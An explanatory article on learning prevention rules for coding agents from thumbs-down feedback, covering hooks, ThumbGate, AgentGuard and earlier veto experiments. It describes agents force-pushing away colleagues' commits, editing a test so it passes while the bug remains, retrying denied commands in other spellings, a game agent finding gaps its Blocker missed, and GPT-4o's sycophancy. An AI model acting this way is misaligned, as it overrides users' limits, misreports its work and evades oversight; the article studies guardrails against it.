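# Learning prevention rules from thumbs-down feedback on AI agent actions, and whether the rules generalise

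## Why agents repeat rejected actions, and what a prevention rule is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages for a user, usually in a long series of steps. The user can reject an action with a thumbs-down, with or without giving a reason. If the user also explains what the agent should have done, the feedback is a correction. Several research groups and at least one software product now turn such feedback into prevention rules. A prevention rule specifies an action to avoid and when to avoid it, and it still applies after the conversation ends.

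A rule learned from feedback can wrongly allow or wrongly refuse an action, and both mistakes are harmful once an agent has real access. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety checks that adapt to user reports, points out that a wrong permission can leak private data or let an unsafe action through, while a wrong refusal can block legitimate work.

### How a correction gets lost

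A tool call is one action that an agent proposes or takes through a tool. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the name of the tool that runs shell commands and the text of the command. A session is one continuous working conversation with an agent and may contain hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose an agent is working on a software project that several developers share through Git, a program for recording and exchanging changes. The team keeps its shared version on a branch called main, and developers upload ("push") sets of changes, called commits, to it. Git normally rejects a push that would discard commits already on the shared branch. Force-pushing overrides this check and replaces the shared branch with the sender's copy, which removes any commits missing from that copy. When Git rejects the agent's push, the agent adds the option `--force`. Two colleagues' commits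 disappear from main, and the user gives a thumbs-down.

The guide to ThumbGate, an open-source tool that makes rules from feedback on coding agents, opens with an example of this accident, the complaint "force-pushed to main, lost commits". *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on models that judge proposed actions, lists 28 rule templates. It recommends "block" as the default for force-pushing and "allow" for pushing to one specific repository. Pushing is routine, and only some kinds of push, to some branches, do damage.

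The thumbs-down may well affect the rest of the session, because it becomes part of the context window, the text on which the model bases its next step. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any given text. Each session starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a page of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code. So when the same push is refused on Tuesday, the context window contains no trace of Monday's complaint, and whatever led the model to add `--force` on Monday is still in its weights.

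A correction may be lost even before the session ends. When a long conversation fills the context window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this can lose important details. A correction must be stored outside the conversation to outlast the session reliably.

### Weights, text memory and checks

A developer can use the feedback to change the model's weights by fine-tuning it, i.e. training it further on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The paid version of ThumbGate exports records for this purpose, each pairing an action the user approved with one the user rejected for the same request. If the training worked, the agent would propose fewer force-pushes, whereas a check can only catch them after the agent proposes them.

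But a thumbs-down gives only one example of a rejected action, with no approved action to compare it with. Training on so little may change nothing, or may change behaviour that nobody complained about. Many users of commercial models cannot change the weights at all, and a team that switches models loses whatever it trained into the old one. Kim and colleagues consider repeated fine-tuning often impractical because users report failures only occasionally and some of their reports are wrong.

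A text memory takes far fewer resources. In Claude Code, the user can write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent can keep notes based on the user's corrections. The software loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. Anthropic advises users to add an entry to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. For the lost commits, the entry could be a single line, "Never force-push to main."

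That line influences the model's output but doesn't prevent anything. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as context and "not enforced configuration". It adds that the model follows long files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory entries. Sources disagree about how serious this weakness is. The guide to ThumbGate calls prompt rules mere suggestions, but its developer sells an alternative. Gillen expected to reach the same conclusion from experiments described in *From prompt rules to failing tests*, a post on a personal blog. Instead, current models followed clearly stated rules well, although the same instruction file had failed almost every time on the previous generation. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on turning corrections into lasting rules, however, found that agents don't always act on a correction they have in memory.

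A pre-action check works at a different point. It is a program or a model that inspects a tool call before it runs and can stop it. In Claude Code the user installs one as a "PreToolUse hook", and Anthropic documents the sequence:

- The model proposes a tool call.
- Before running it, Claude Code passes the tool's name and arguments to the user's script.
- The script either raises no objection, in which case the call goes on to the normal permission procedure, or denies the call and gives a reason.
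- After a denial Claude Code cancels the call and hands the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

To catch the force-push, the script would look for `git push` together with `--force` and `main`. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, also puts checks around the agent's tool calls, without changing the agent's model. Each check receives the agent's current plan and the proposed call, and can pass the call, block it or return feedback for another attempt.

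A check written as a fixed program gives the same answer to the same call every time, but it catches only what its author described. For example, a script that searches for `--force` misses two other ways to force a Git push: the short option `-f`, and a plus sign before the branch name, as in `git push origin +main`. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares four coding agents under one rules file, acknowledges that its filter, which had no model in its path, works because each boundary fitted into a table of forbidden requests that could be drawn up in advance. An instruction such as "Take care with branches that other people depend on" does not fit into such a table. A model acting as the check could apply that instruction, but would sometimes misjudge it.

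Each of these devices is a guardrail, a check or instruction meant to keep an agent from harmful or unwanted actions. People usually write guardrails before the agent goes into use, whereas a prevention rule is derived from past feedback. Deriving a general rule from one or more particular cases is called rule induction, and the situations in which a rule is meant to apply are its scope. A prevention rule can be text, a check, or both. For example, Zhou and colleagues' system gives the agent each relevant rule as guidance and adds a check where it can validate one.

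Feedback can also report that a safety check blocked something the user wanted. Kim and colleagues' guardrail learns from both kinds of mistake, so some of its stored rules recommend refusing an action and others recommend allowing it.

### What ThumbGate claims

ThumbGate is a product that turns feedback on AI agents' actions into prevention rules. It runs on the user's own machine and connects to coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. It stores typed feedback as "lessons" and promotes some of them to rules. A hook then compares later tool calls with those rules. Igor Ganapolsky designed and maintains ThumbGate, and publishes it under the MIT licence, with a free tier and a paid one at $19 a month.

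The broadest version of the claim appears in an earlier ThumbGate README, written in late April 2026 or later: a thumbs-down becomes a check that permanently blocks the pattern "across every session, every model, every agent", and one developer's thumbs-down "protects the whole team". In the README's force-push example, the agent force-pushes to main in session 1 and the user gives a thumbs-down. The check blocks the command in session 2, and from session 3 on the mistake never happens again.

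A later README of ThumbGate, from 21 May 2026 or after, no longer contains the broad claim and describes something more modest:

- By default a matching force-push produces a warning and a log entry, and the command still runs. The user has to switch on a strict mode to have it denied. Only detected leaks of secrets and two kinds of command that would disable ThumbGate itself meet a hard block from the start.
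- Different agents share rules if the user has configured them to read the same local store.
- Automatic synchronisation across a team is not generally available. Users of the paid tier can export lessons as a file and import them elsewhere.
- ThumbGate does not change model weights.

The later text also corrects the earlier one's claim that the hook stops a call before it reaches the model, without using any tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). The model has already produced the proposal by the time the hook receives it.

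The broad wording is still the one worth examining because other tools invite the same expectation and parts of it are true almost by design. A rule stored in a database on disk remains there the next day. A text pattern matches `git push --force` whichever model wrote the command, and Gillen makes the same point about automated checks on code. But the design cannot guarantee that next week's mistake will look enough like the first one to match, that a different model would make it in the same form, or that a colleague's project would prohibit the same actions.

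Nobody outside the project appears to have published an evaluation of ThumbGate. Its package pages are reasonable evidence of how the software is meant to work, but they provide no evidence that its rules reduce repeated mistakes.

### Rules that miss, rules that overreach, and transfer

A rule overfits when it copies accidental details of the case it came from and so misses similar cases. For example, a rule against the exact text `git push --force origin main` lets `git push -f origin main` through. It also fails to protect any other branch the team shares, such as release.

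Overgeneralisation is the opposite fault, where a rule made for one case also covers acceptable actions. A ban on every force-push would prevent the lost commits, but developers routinely tidy the history of a branch that only they use and then have to force-push it. The sample lesson in the later ThumbGate README rejects force-pushing to main but permits a variant of it on feature branches (side branches for one piece of work). This variant fails if it would overwrite commits the sender has not yet seen.

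A false positive occurs when a rule blocks or flags a legitimate action. A single rule can both miss real cases and produce false positives. The script that searches for the words `git push --force` allows the short form, `git push -f`, and also blocks a harmless command that searches the project's documentation for those words.

A rule transfers if it works unchanged in a setting other than the one where it was learned. If a developer's thumbs-down in Claude Code produces a rule, and that same rule later stops a force-push by Codex in a colleague's repository without blocking the colleague's legitimate pushes, the rule has transferred. If the colleague instead installs the same software and gives new thumbs-downs that produce new rules, the learning method has worked twice, but no rule has transferred. Zhou and colleagues test their system with three models, starting with an empty rule store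 for each model, each user and each benchmark. Their experiment can therefore show that the method works with several models, but it was not designed to test whether a rule learned with one model helps another.

The thumbs-downs in this research also generally don't come from real users. Zhou and colleagues use simulated users to generate the corrections in their main experiments, and Kim and colleagues simulate a stream of occasional failure reports. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on learning guardrails from the failures of coding agents, starts from 642 documented failures with no user votes attached. Its method condenses findings from 461 of the failure records into 15 guardrails, then tests them on 100 other tasks that were not used to learn the rules, called held-out tasks.

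The path from feedback to an enforced rule has roughly these steps, some of which a given system may merge or skip:

1. A user rejects an action, or objects that a check has blocked a wanted one.
2. The system stores the verdict together with the tool call and its circumstances.
3. A program or a model writes a rule from one or more stored cases and sets its scope.
4. The system decides whether the evidence is strong enough for the rule to act.
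5. In later sessions the agent receives the rule as text, or a check compares proposed tool calls with it and warns or blocks.
6. Further feedback confirms, narrows or removes the rule.

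## What a thumbs-down tells the system and what it leaves out

The guide to ThumbGate shows that when a user types "thumbs down — force-pushed to main, lost commits", the software stores a negative signal, the user's words, three tags and the domain "version-control". The thumbs-down itself supplies only the signal. If the complaint is vague, ThumbGate's Claude integration can propose a lesson based on the failed tool call and up to eight earlier entries. ThumbGate also gives the user 60 seconds, which they can extend, to add details. A lesson proposed this way is an inference about what the user meant and may or may not be right.

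### Four kinds of feedback event

Users give feedback at different moments, and what a system can conclude depends partly on what the user had seen by then.

| Event | What the user has seen | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The user denies a proposed action | The proposal, but none of its effects | A reason to forbid it, at least for now |
| The user condemns an action already taken | Some or all of its effects | A stronger reason to forbid, if the complaint is about that action |
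| The user objects to a block | The block, and perhaps the reason for it | A reason to allow |
| The user says nothing | Possibly nothing | No clear conclusion |

A user who denies a force-push at a permission prompt may mean "never do this" or "wait until I've looked". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, asks what "deny" means when agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. After the denial, the agent might retry the force-push with the short option `-f`, or it might merge colleagues' commits into its local copy and push normally. The user would probably object to the retry and welcome the merge, but the denial doesn't explicitly cover either.

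A user who gives a thumbs-down after the event knows what went wrong, but whether they give one depends on luck. If no colleague had pushed that morning, the same command would have destroyed nothing and the user would have had no reason to complain. The system would then have no negative example, even though the agent had taken the same risk.

A user who objects to a block is asking for permission and may be in a hurry. Kim and colleagues list several ways in which such reports can mislead: users disagree with one another, blame the wrong cause, or present a preference as a safety concern. Still, when a developer objects that a check stopped a force-push to a branch nobody else uses, the system gets evidence that the check is too broad, which it could not get from any number of complaints about lost commits.

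Users most often give no feedback, and this is the hardest response to interpret. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back against the agent's response in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in 4.5%. Language models assigned the pushback labels, and the developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The remaining turns can't safely be counted as approval, because only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the users' commits, and users deleted most of the rest. Deleting code is also a judgment on it, but a system that collects only messages and votes misses it. Users may also give no feedback because they didn't see what the agent did. Those interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) did not follow the whole record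 of the agent's actions, and some cared mainly about the final result.

Even an explicit message needs interpretation. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, gives a model written instructions for recognising pushback. Users are pushing back when they correct the agent, stop it, or change the approach because of what it did, but not when they add information the agent could not have had. By that standard, "we don't push to main during release week" might not count as pushback, yet a user who wrote it would want the system to learn a rule from it.

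### What the vote leaves out

A thumbs-down doesn't identify which step was at fault. Suppose an agent starts from an old copy of main, works for forty steps and tries to push. Git rejects the push, so the agent retries with `--force`. An hour later the user notices that commits are missing and gives a thumbs-down to the agent's last message, which reports that the task is finished. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chooses the earliest if there are several. Here that is starting from the old copy, because an ordinary push would have worked if the agent had fetched the latest version first and nobody had pushed in the meantime. Even when the decisive error is correctly identified, a prevention rule may do better to target a different step. In this case it would do better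 to target `--force`, because that was the last point at which a check could have saved the commits.

Correct diagnoses are also hard to get. The best method in the 2025 paper identified the decisive step in only 8.77% of failures in a hand-crafted system of several cooperating agents. *FALAT* (2026), a later method that traces how each step depends on earlier ones, reached 29.1% on runs from hand-crafted systems and 46.0% on runs from automatically generated ones. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another compares the rankings wrongly at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. A user who rejects the answer has seen only step 19. Human reviewers can't easily supply the diagnosis either. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous. The force-push is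 easier to diagnose than most failures because a single command removed the commits and the log contains that command.

A thumbs-down doesn't show whether an action was harmful or merely unwanted. A user can give the same vote to lost commits and to a badly worded commit message. Anthropic needed two separate scales to compare harmful actions in Claude Code sessions, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One measured severity, from 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A thumbs-down provides neither score. The lost commits would presumably score low on severity if a colleague still had them on a laptop and could push them again, and considerably higher if nobody had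 a copy.

A thumbs-down on a force-push doesn't show how long the objection lasts or whom it should apply to. The user may object to force-pushing in general, to force-pushing main, or to pushing anything before Friday's release. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model judge whether negative feedback from real chat conversations should apply to every future user with the same question. The model classified only 47.9% that way, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1%. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That would be a bad rule to apply to everyone but might be an excellent permanent rule for this user, so the 47.9% doesn't measure how much feedback is worth remembering. It suggests that, at least in chat, about half of negative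 feedback is unsafe to apply to other users without a closer look.

Unlike some permission prompts, a thumbs-down doesn't let users choose how long their decision applies. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer.

A thumbs-down doesn't show what the user wanted instead. The agent could have merged the colleagues' work, pushed to a side branch, or stopped to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval interfaces, contrasts products that offer only allow and deny, such as ChatGPT Actions, with those that also accept comments, such as Devin's plan reviews. Without a comment, a model has to infer the preferred alternative from the verdict and may produce a rule nobody intended.

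Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the extra detail helps. They had a model damage answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by removing the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive users. Another model then tried to repair each answer, with or without simulated feedback. The figures are the shares of answers repaired. They tested the two less detailed kinds of feedback on 100 prompts for each of four types of damage.

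| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Feedback of only "something is wrong" therefore helps somewhat, and an explanation helps about three times as much. But the simulated feedback was always accurate, and the model used it to repair the same answer that the feedback was about. A prevention rule has to help with a different action in a later session, where a vague complaint is likely to be less useful.

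### What nobody sees after a block

Suppose the system now blocks every force-push, and over the next month it blocks ten. Two would have destroyed commits, and the other eight would have tidied up branches that only one developer uses. None of the ten runs, so nobody observes the result. The developer objects once and otherwise lets the agent find another way. The system therefore has one piece of evidence against its rule when it should have eight.

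A rule that wrongly blocks an action can stay in force indefinitely because its mistakes leave so little trace. Mistakes are easier to notice when a rule wrongly allows an action. For example, if it allows a push that erases commits, somebody complains.

Kim and colleagues' guardrail keeps separate counts of the reports that support and contradict each broad rule. The counts start with the reports that produced the rule and change only if the rule receives further feedback after the system has used it. A rule with no contradicting reports may be correct, or it may have blocked legitimate work without the user objecting. Objections are easier to obtain in the experiments than in practice because the simulated reports come from labelled test cases. A wrongful refusal can therefore produce a report even when a real user would not have noticed the block.

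Users can appeal only against blocks they know about. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checks tool calls in place of the user. *Auto Mode*, an independent guide to Claude Code, notes that denied commands used to fail silently. Since version 2.1.89, the user gets a notification and can retry the command from a list. After a denial, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent finds another route, the user has little reason to judge the denial.

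A count of blocked actions doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, contained a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure would be the same if half of the denied commands had been harmless.

According to ThumbGate's guide, the software automatically lowers its confidence in checks with many false positives, but someone has to identify the false positives first. The default setting warns and lets the command run, which preserves the evidence needed to identify them but also lets the agent destroy the commits again.

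### How reliable the votes are

Nobody appears to have measured how often a thumbs-down on an agent's tool call is justified. The evidence about approvals is better, but discouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the proposed commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which a research vendor replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

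The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to promote auto mode, so developers may do better on real projects. But other evidence supports the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

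An approved force-push is therefore weak evidence for a rule that allows force-pushing. Some products nonetheless turn one click into something close to such a rule. In Claude Code, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Asking them to confirm more decisions might not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that asking more often can make a system less safe, though it tested this on scored data, not on people.

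Denials may be more deliberate than approvals, because a user has to break the habit of approving to make one. Anthropic's experiment can't confirm this, because the company reports only how the testers responded to the dangerous commands, not how often they rejected harmless ones.

Research on chat conversations comes closer to ordinary complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement). An automatic classifier based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise was sometimes a misleading guide to good behaviour, because some users praised the model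 for complying with harmful requests. Using the content of negative feedback improved a model's answers to short questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that such results underrate the feedback because the evaluation is faulty. With real feedback, their larger model resolved 89% of the users' complaints, against 70% without it. Yet when only the version written with feedback solved the problem, a model acting as judge preferred that version 34% of the time. This is a serious objection to relying on such judges, but the evidence is weaker for real feedback than for simulated feedback. Human annotators agreed closely with the automatic test of whether a problem had been solved in the simulated cases (a kappa of 0.81), but only weakly in the real ones (0.24).

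Votes can also be biased in the same direction across many users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI still considered a thumbs-down a usually reliable sign that something had gone wrong. But it concluded that several changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the votes contributed. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),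 was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that most voters share. A user may give a thumbs-down to an agent's request for confirmation because it is a nuisance, even though the same request would have saved the commits a week earlier. If many users do this, a system could learn to allow the dangerous push, and the votes would appear to support that strongly.

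Researchers who test a system with deliberately wrong labels know how many labels they changed. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which studies training on records that show the outcome only for the decision actually taken, acknowledges that real feedback contains an unknown proportion of mistakes, arrives late, and concentrates on some kinds of error. In a shared system, some feedback may also be hostile.

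### An early experiment with vetoes

Before language-model agents existed, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to learn from a much more complete form of feedback than a thumbs-down. They wanted agents to learn video games by reinforcement learning, i.e. by trying actions and receiving rewards, without ever causing a "catastrophe". They defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

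The procedure had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. The system stored each situation and proposed action, together with whether the human had blocked it.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block whenever in doubt, accepting false positives in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
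3. The Blocker replaced the human, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

This design removed most of the ambiguity of a thumbs-down. Because the overseer watched every frame, an unblocked action counted as permitted. A catastrophe was by definition unacceptable under any circumstances. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the action to blame was the one the overseer was judging. In Pong, they also decided in advance that the Blocker would replace a forbidden move with "up".

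In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other game-playing agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were free to cause them kept causing some.

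Road Runner was harder. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames it found one, in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. The people who made the labelling errors had designed the task and were watching for one clearly defined event.

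Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *C* is the total time the human spends, *t* the time to judge one situation, *ρ* the number of situations the human sees for each catastrophic one, and *N* the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. A trained agent attempts catastrophes far less often, which raises *ρ* to about 100,000 and the total to 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the expected total was at least a year.

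They suggested several ways to reduce this burden. A human could explain why an action was catastrophic, which might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. In some environments, a program could block any action that seemed to lead somewhere unfamiliar and send it to a human to review later for safety. Reviewing actions blocked by a prevention rule in this way would also provide evidence about them without waiting for a user to appeal.

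## Writing a rule from a rejected action, and setting its scope

After a user gives a thumbs-down over lost commits, a person or program still has to decide which action the rule should forbid, in which circumstances, and what the agent should do instead.

*AgentGuard* describes this work in the most detail, but it starts with more information than a vote provides. Each of its failure records contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results, and the changes to the project's files. Reviewers also marked one abnormal action in every record the method learns from, so it doesn't have to find the step at fault, which automatic methods still misidentify more often than not.

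### From a failure to a rule with five fields

The method begins by summarising the marked action as a "finding":

finding = (context, action, outcome, support, stage)

The context is the instruction and the circumstances, the outcome is the harm, the support is the evidence in the record, and the stage is the point in the work where the action happened. Steps far from the marked action can matter too, because an earlier instruction may contain a restriction that still applied, and a later step may reveal the damage.

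In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, which compare the software's results with the expected ones. A test fails because of the bug, and the agent changes the expected result so that the test passes but the bug remains. The context is the instruction and the failed test, the action is the edit to the test, and the outcome is a weaker test and an unfixed bug. The support is the instruction, the test's output and a record of the changed lines. The stage is changing the project and checking the result.

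*AgentGuard* then turns each finding into a candidate rule:

rule = (When, DoNot, Unless, Instead, ApplyAt)

The finding's context becomes the rule's When field, its action becomes DoNot, and its stage becomes ApplyAt. The Unless field lists circumstances in which the task permits the same action, and stays empty if there are none. The Instead field gives the smallest change that avoids the harm and still serves the user's goal. The rule also links to its evidence, so a reader can look up why it exists.

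| Field | Edited test | Lost commits |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task requires a fix to the source code, and the test exposes the bug | A push would remove other people's commits from a shared branch |
| DoNot | Change the test to get past the failure | Force the push, with any option or spelling |
| Unless | The task explicitly requires correcting the test | The user has explicitly asked to replace the branch's history |
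| Instead | Fix the source code and run the test again | Fetch the missing commits, merge them and push normally; ask the user if the merge fails |
| ApplyAt | Changing the project and checking the result | Before any push |

The "Edited test" column follows the paper, and the "Lost commits" column applies the same format to the force-push. The paper's closest guardrail to the force-push case, in its abbreviated form, is more general. It requires the agent to verify the target of a version-control action and its own authority to act, preserve the user's changes, and inspect the result. An agent that read this would still have to work out that `--force` endangers a colleague's commits.

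The Unless field lets an agent correct a test that really is wrong, which the rule about tests would otherwise prevent. Without the Instead field, an agent that may not force its push still has a rejected push and an unfinished task, and may try a worse workaround. Handwritten rules often lack both fields. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a six-week case study of one person's rules for coding agents, cites a survey of 99 practitioners. In that survey, 78% of developers reported modifying rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

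A rule in this format can still copy accidental details. *AgentGuard* replaces repository names, file paths and error messages with general descriptions, but only if that doesn't change when the rule applies. This restriction is easy to follow for an error message that varies between Git versions, but harder for the branch name "main". Replacing "main" with "any shared branch" would extend the rule to the release branch, which the restriction forbids, even though a user who had just lost commits would probably want that. So the restriction helps only if the rule's author already knows where the rule should apply.

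### How 461 findings became 15 guardrails

The 461 records produced 461 findings, and each finding produced one candidate rule. Many of these overlapped. *AgentGuard* repeats three operations until the set of rules stops changing:

- It merges duplicates, i.e. rules that forbid the same action at the same stage under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. The merged rule keeps the evidence from both.
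- It lets a general rule absorb a specific one (subsumption), provided that the general rule covers the same cases and restricts no further legitimate behaviour. Any exceptions in the specific rule carry over.
- It keeps conflicting rules apart, or makes their conditions more precise, when they prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action.

Complaints about `git push --force` to main and `git push -f` to main would produce duplicate rules. A rule protecting all shared branches could replace a separate rule protecting release. "Never force-push" would be too broad a replacement, because it would also stop developers from tidying branches that only they use. If another rule requires the agent to force-push after tidying such a branch, it conflicts with "Never force-push" until both rules specify whose branches they cover.

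Each surviving rule must rest on evidence in the records, depend on something the agent can observe before acting, offer a clear alternative, and not interfere with legitimate work. The second requirement matters for the force-push rule because an agent must fetch the current state of the branch before it can tell whether a push would remove colleagues' commits.

The criterion about legitimate work is much harder to verify. The paper does not describe a set of legitimate actions for testing candidate rules, and in the later evaluation the guardrails led the agent to abandon some legitimate work. The records could not have revealed much of this, because reviewers had selected each one for containing a failure. Each underlying task also contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

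The count of 15 guardrails overstates how far the method compressed its findings. Each guardrail covers about 31 findings on average, but it is a detailed set of instructions with its own conditions, exceptions and steps, and several could probably be counted as small groups of rules. *AgentGuard* sorts the guardrails into five categories by type of action, so that the agent loads only those relevant to its current work. The rule about editing tests belongs with the other rules on changing the project, and the version-control rule belongs with those on files and external systems. All the guardrails are text for the agent to read, and none can stop a tool call.

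### One accident fits many rules

Merging can tidy up rules, but it can't tell the system how broad a rule should have been in the first place. A simple calculation shows how little one accident settles. Take six details of the lost commits:

1. The command used the spelling `--force`.
2. The branch was main.
3. The push removed colleagues' commits.
4. Git had just rejected an ordinary push.
5. The accident happened in this particular repository.
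6. The agent was Claude Code.

For each of the six details, a rule about pushes can either require it or ignore it, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. All of them would have stopped the accident. They range from the narrowest rule, which requires all six details, to the broadest, which requires none and blocks every push.

Suppose a second accident happens in the same repository: Claude Code responds to a rejected push with `git push -f origin release` and removes a colleague's commits from that branch. Any rule that requires the spelling `--force` or the name main would not have blocked this push, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. Later the agent tidies a branch that only the user works on. Git rejects the ordinary push, the agent forces it, and the user is pleased. Half of the 16 rules would have blocked this push because they ignore whether colleagues lose commits, so eight rules remain.

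All eight rules forbid removing colleagues' commits. They differ on whether Git must have rejected a push first, and on whether the rule applies in other repositories and to other agents. A developer who uses only one agent in one repository could give thumbs-down feedback for years without providing evidence about other repositories or agents.

Only the push that the user welcomed ruled out overly broad rules. Complaints alone could not have ruled out even "never push". The calculation also depends on someone having recorded detail 3. Without it, the harmful push to release and the welcome one would look alike, so none of the remaining rules would fit all three events.

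In practice nobody lists 64 rules. A person or a model writes down one that seems sensible, and it might be any of these four:

| Rule | What it misses | What it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `git push --force origin main` | The same push with `-f` or `+main`; all other shared branches | A rewrite of main that the whole team has agreed on |
| Never force-push to main, in any spelling | Forced pushes to other shared branches; deleting a branch | A rewrite of main that the whole team has agreed on |
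| Never force-push | Deleting a shared branch, which needs no force option | Agreed rewrites; tidying a branch that only one developer uses |
| Never push | Deleting a branch through the hosting service's website | All ordinary sharing of work |

In rare cases, a team agrees to rewrite the history of main, for example to remove a password that somebody committed by mistake.

Some ways of broadening a rule disrupt much more useful work than others. Covering every spelling of the command, rather than only the exact one, disrupts almost none. Extending the rule from main to all branches protects release, but interrupts routine work on private branches. Forbidding every push adds very little protection and prevents the agent from delivering anything. If main is the team's only shared branch, "never force-push to main, in any spelling" is probably the best of the four.

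All four rules describe the command, but the user objected to its effect. The rule in the five-field table forbids the effect and so avoids most of the errors listed here, but a check has to query the server to apply it.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* addresses this problem with separate templates. One covers both force-pushing and deleting a ref (Git's term for a named pointer, such as a branch), so its recommended default of "block" also applies to the deletion that "never force-push" would miss. Another covers rewriting history and has a recommended default of "ask". Asking avoids banning an action that is sometimes legitimate, but it relies on a user who may approve almost everything.

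### Matching the text or interpreting the rule

A program can apply any of the four rules in the table by checking the command, provided that the program's author knows every way the command can be written. It can't determine from the command alone whether a branch is shared or whether the team has agreed to a rewrite.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran a guard of this kind in daily use. It compared each shell command with regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of character strings). According to the session logs, it blocked all four force-pushes the agents attempted, but the count doesn't show whether any were legitimate.

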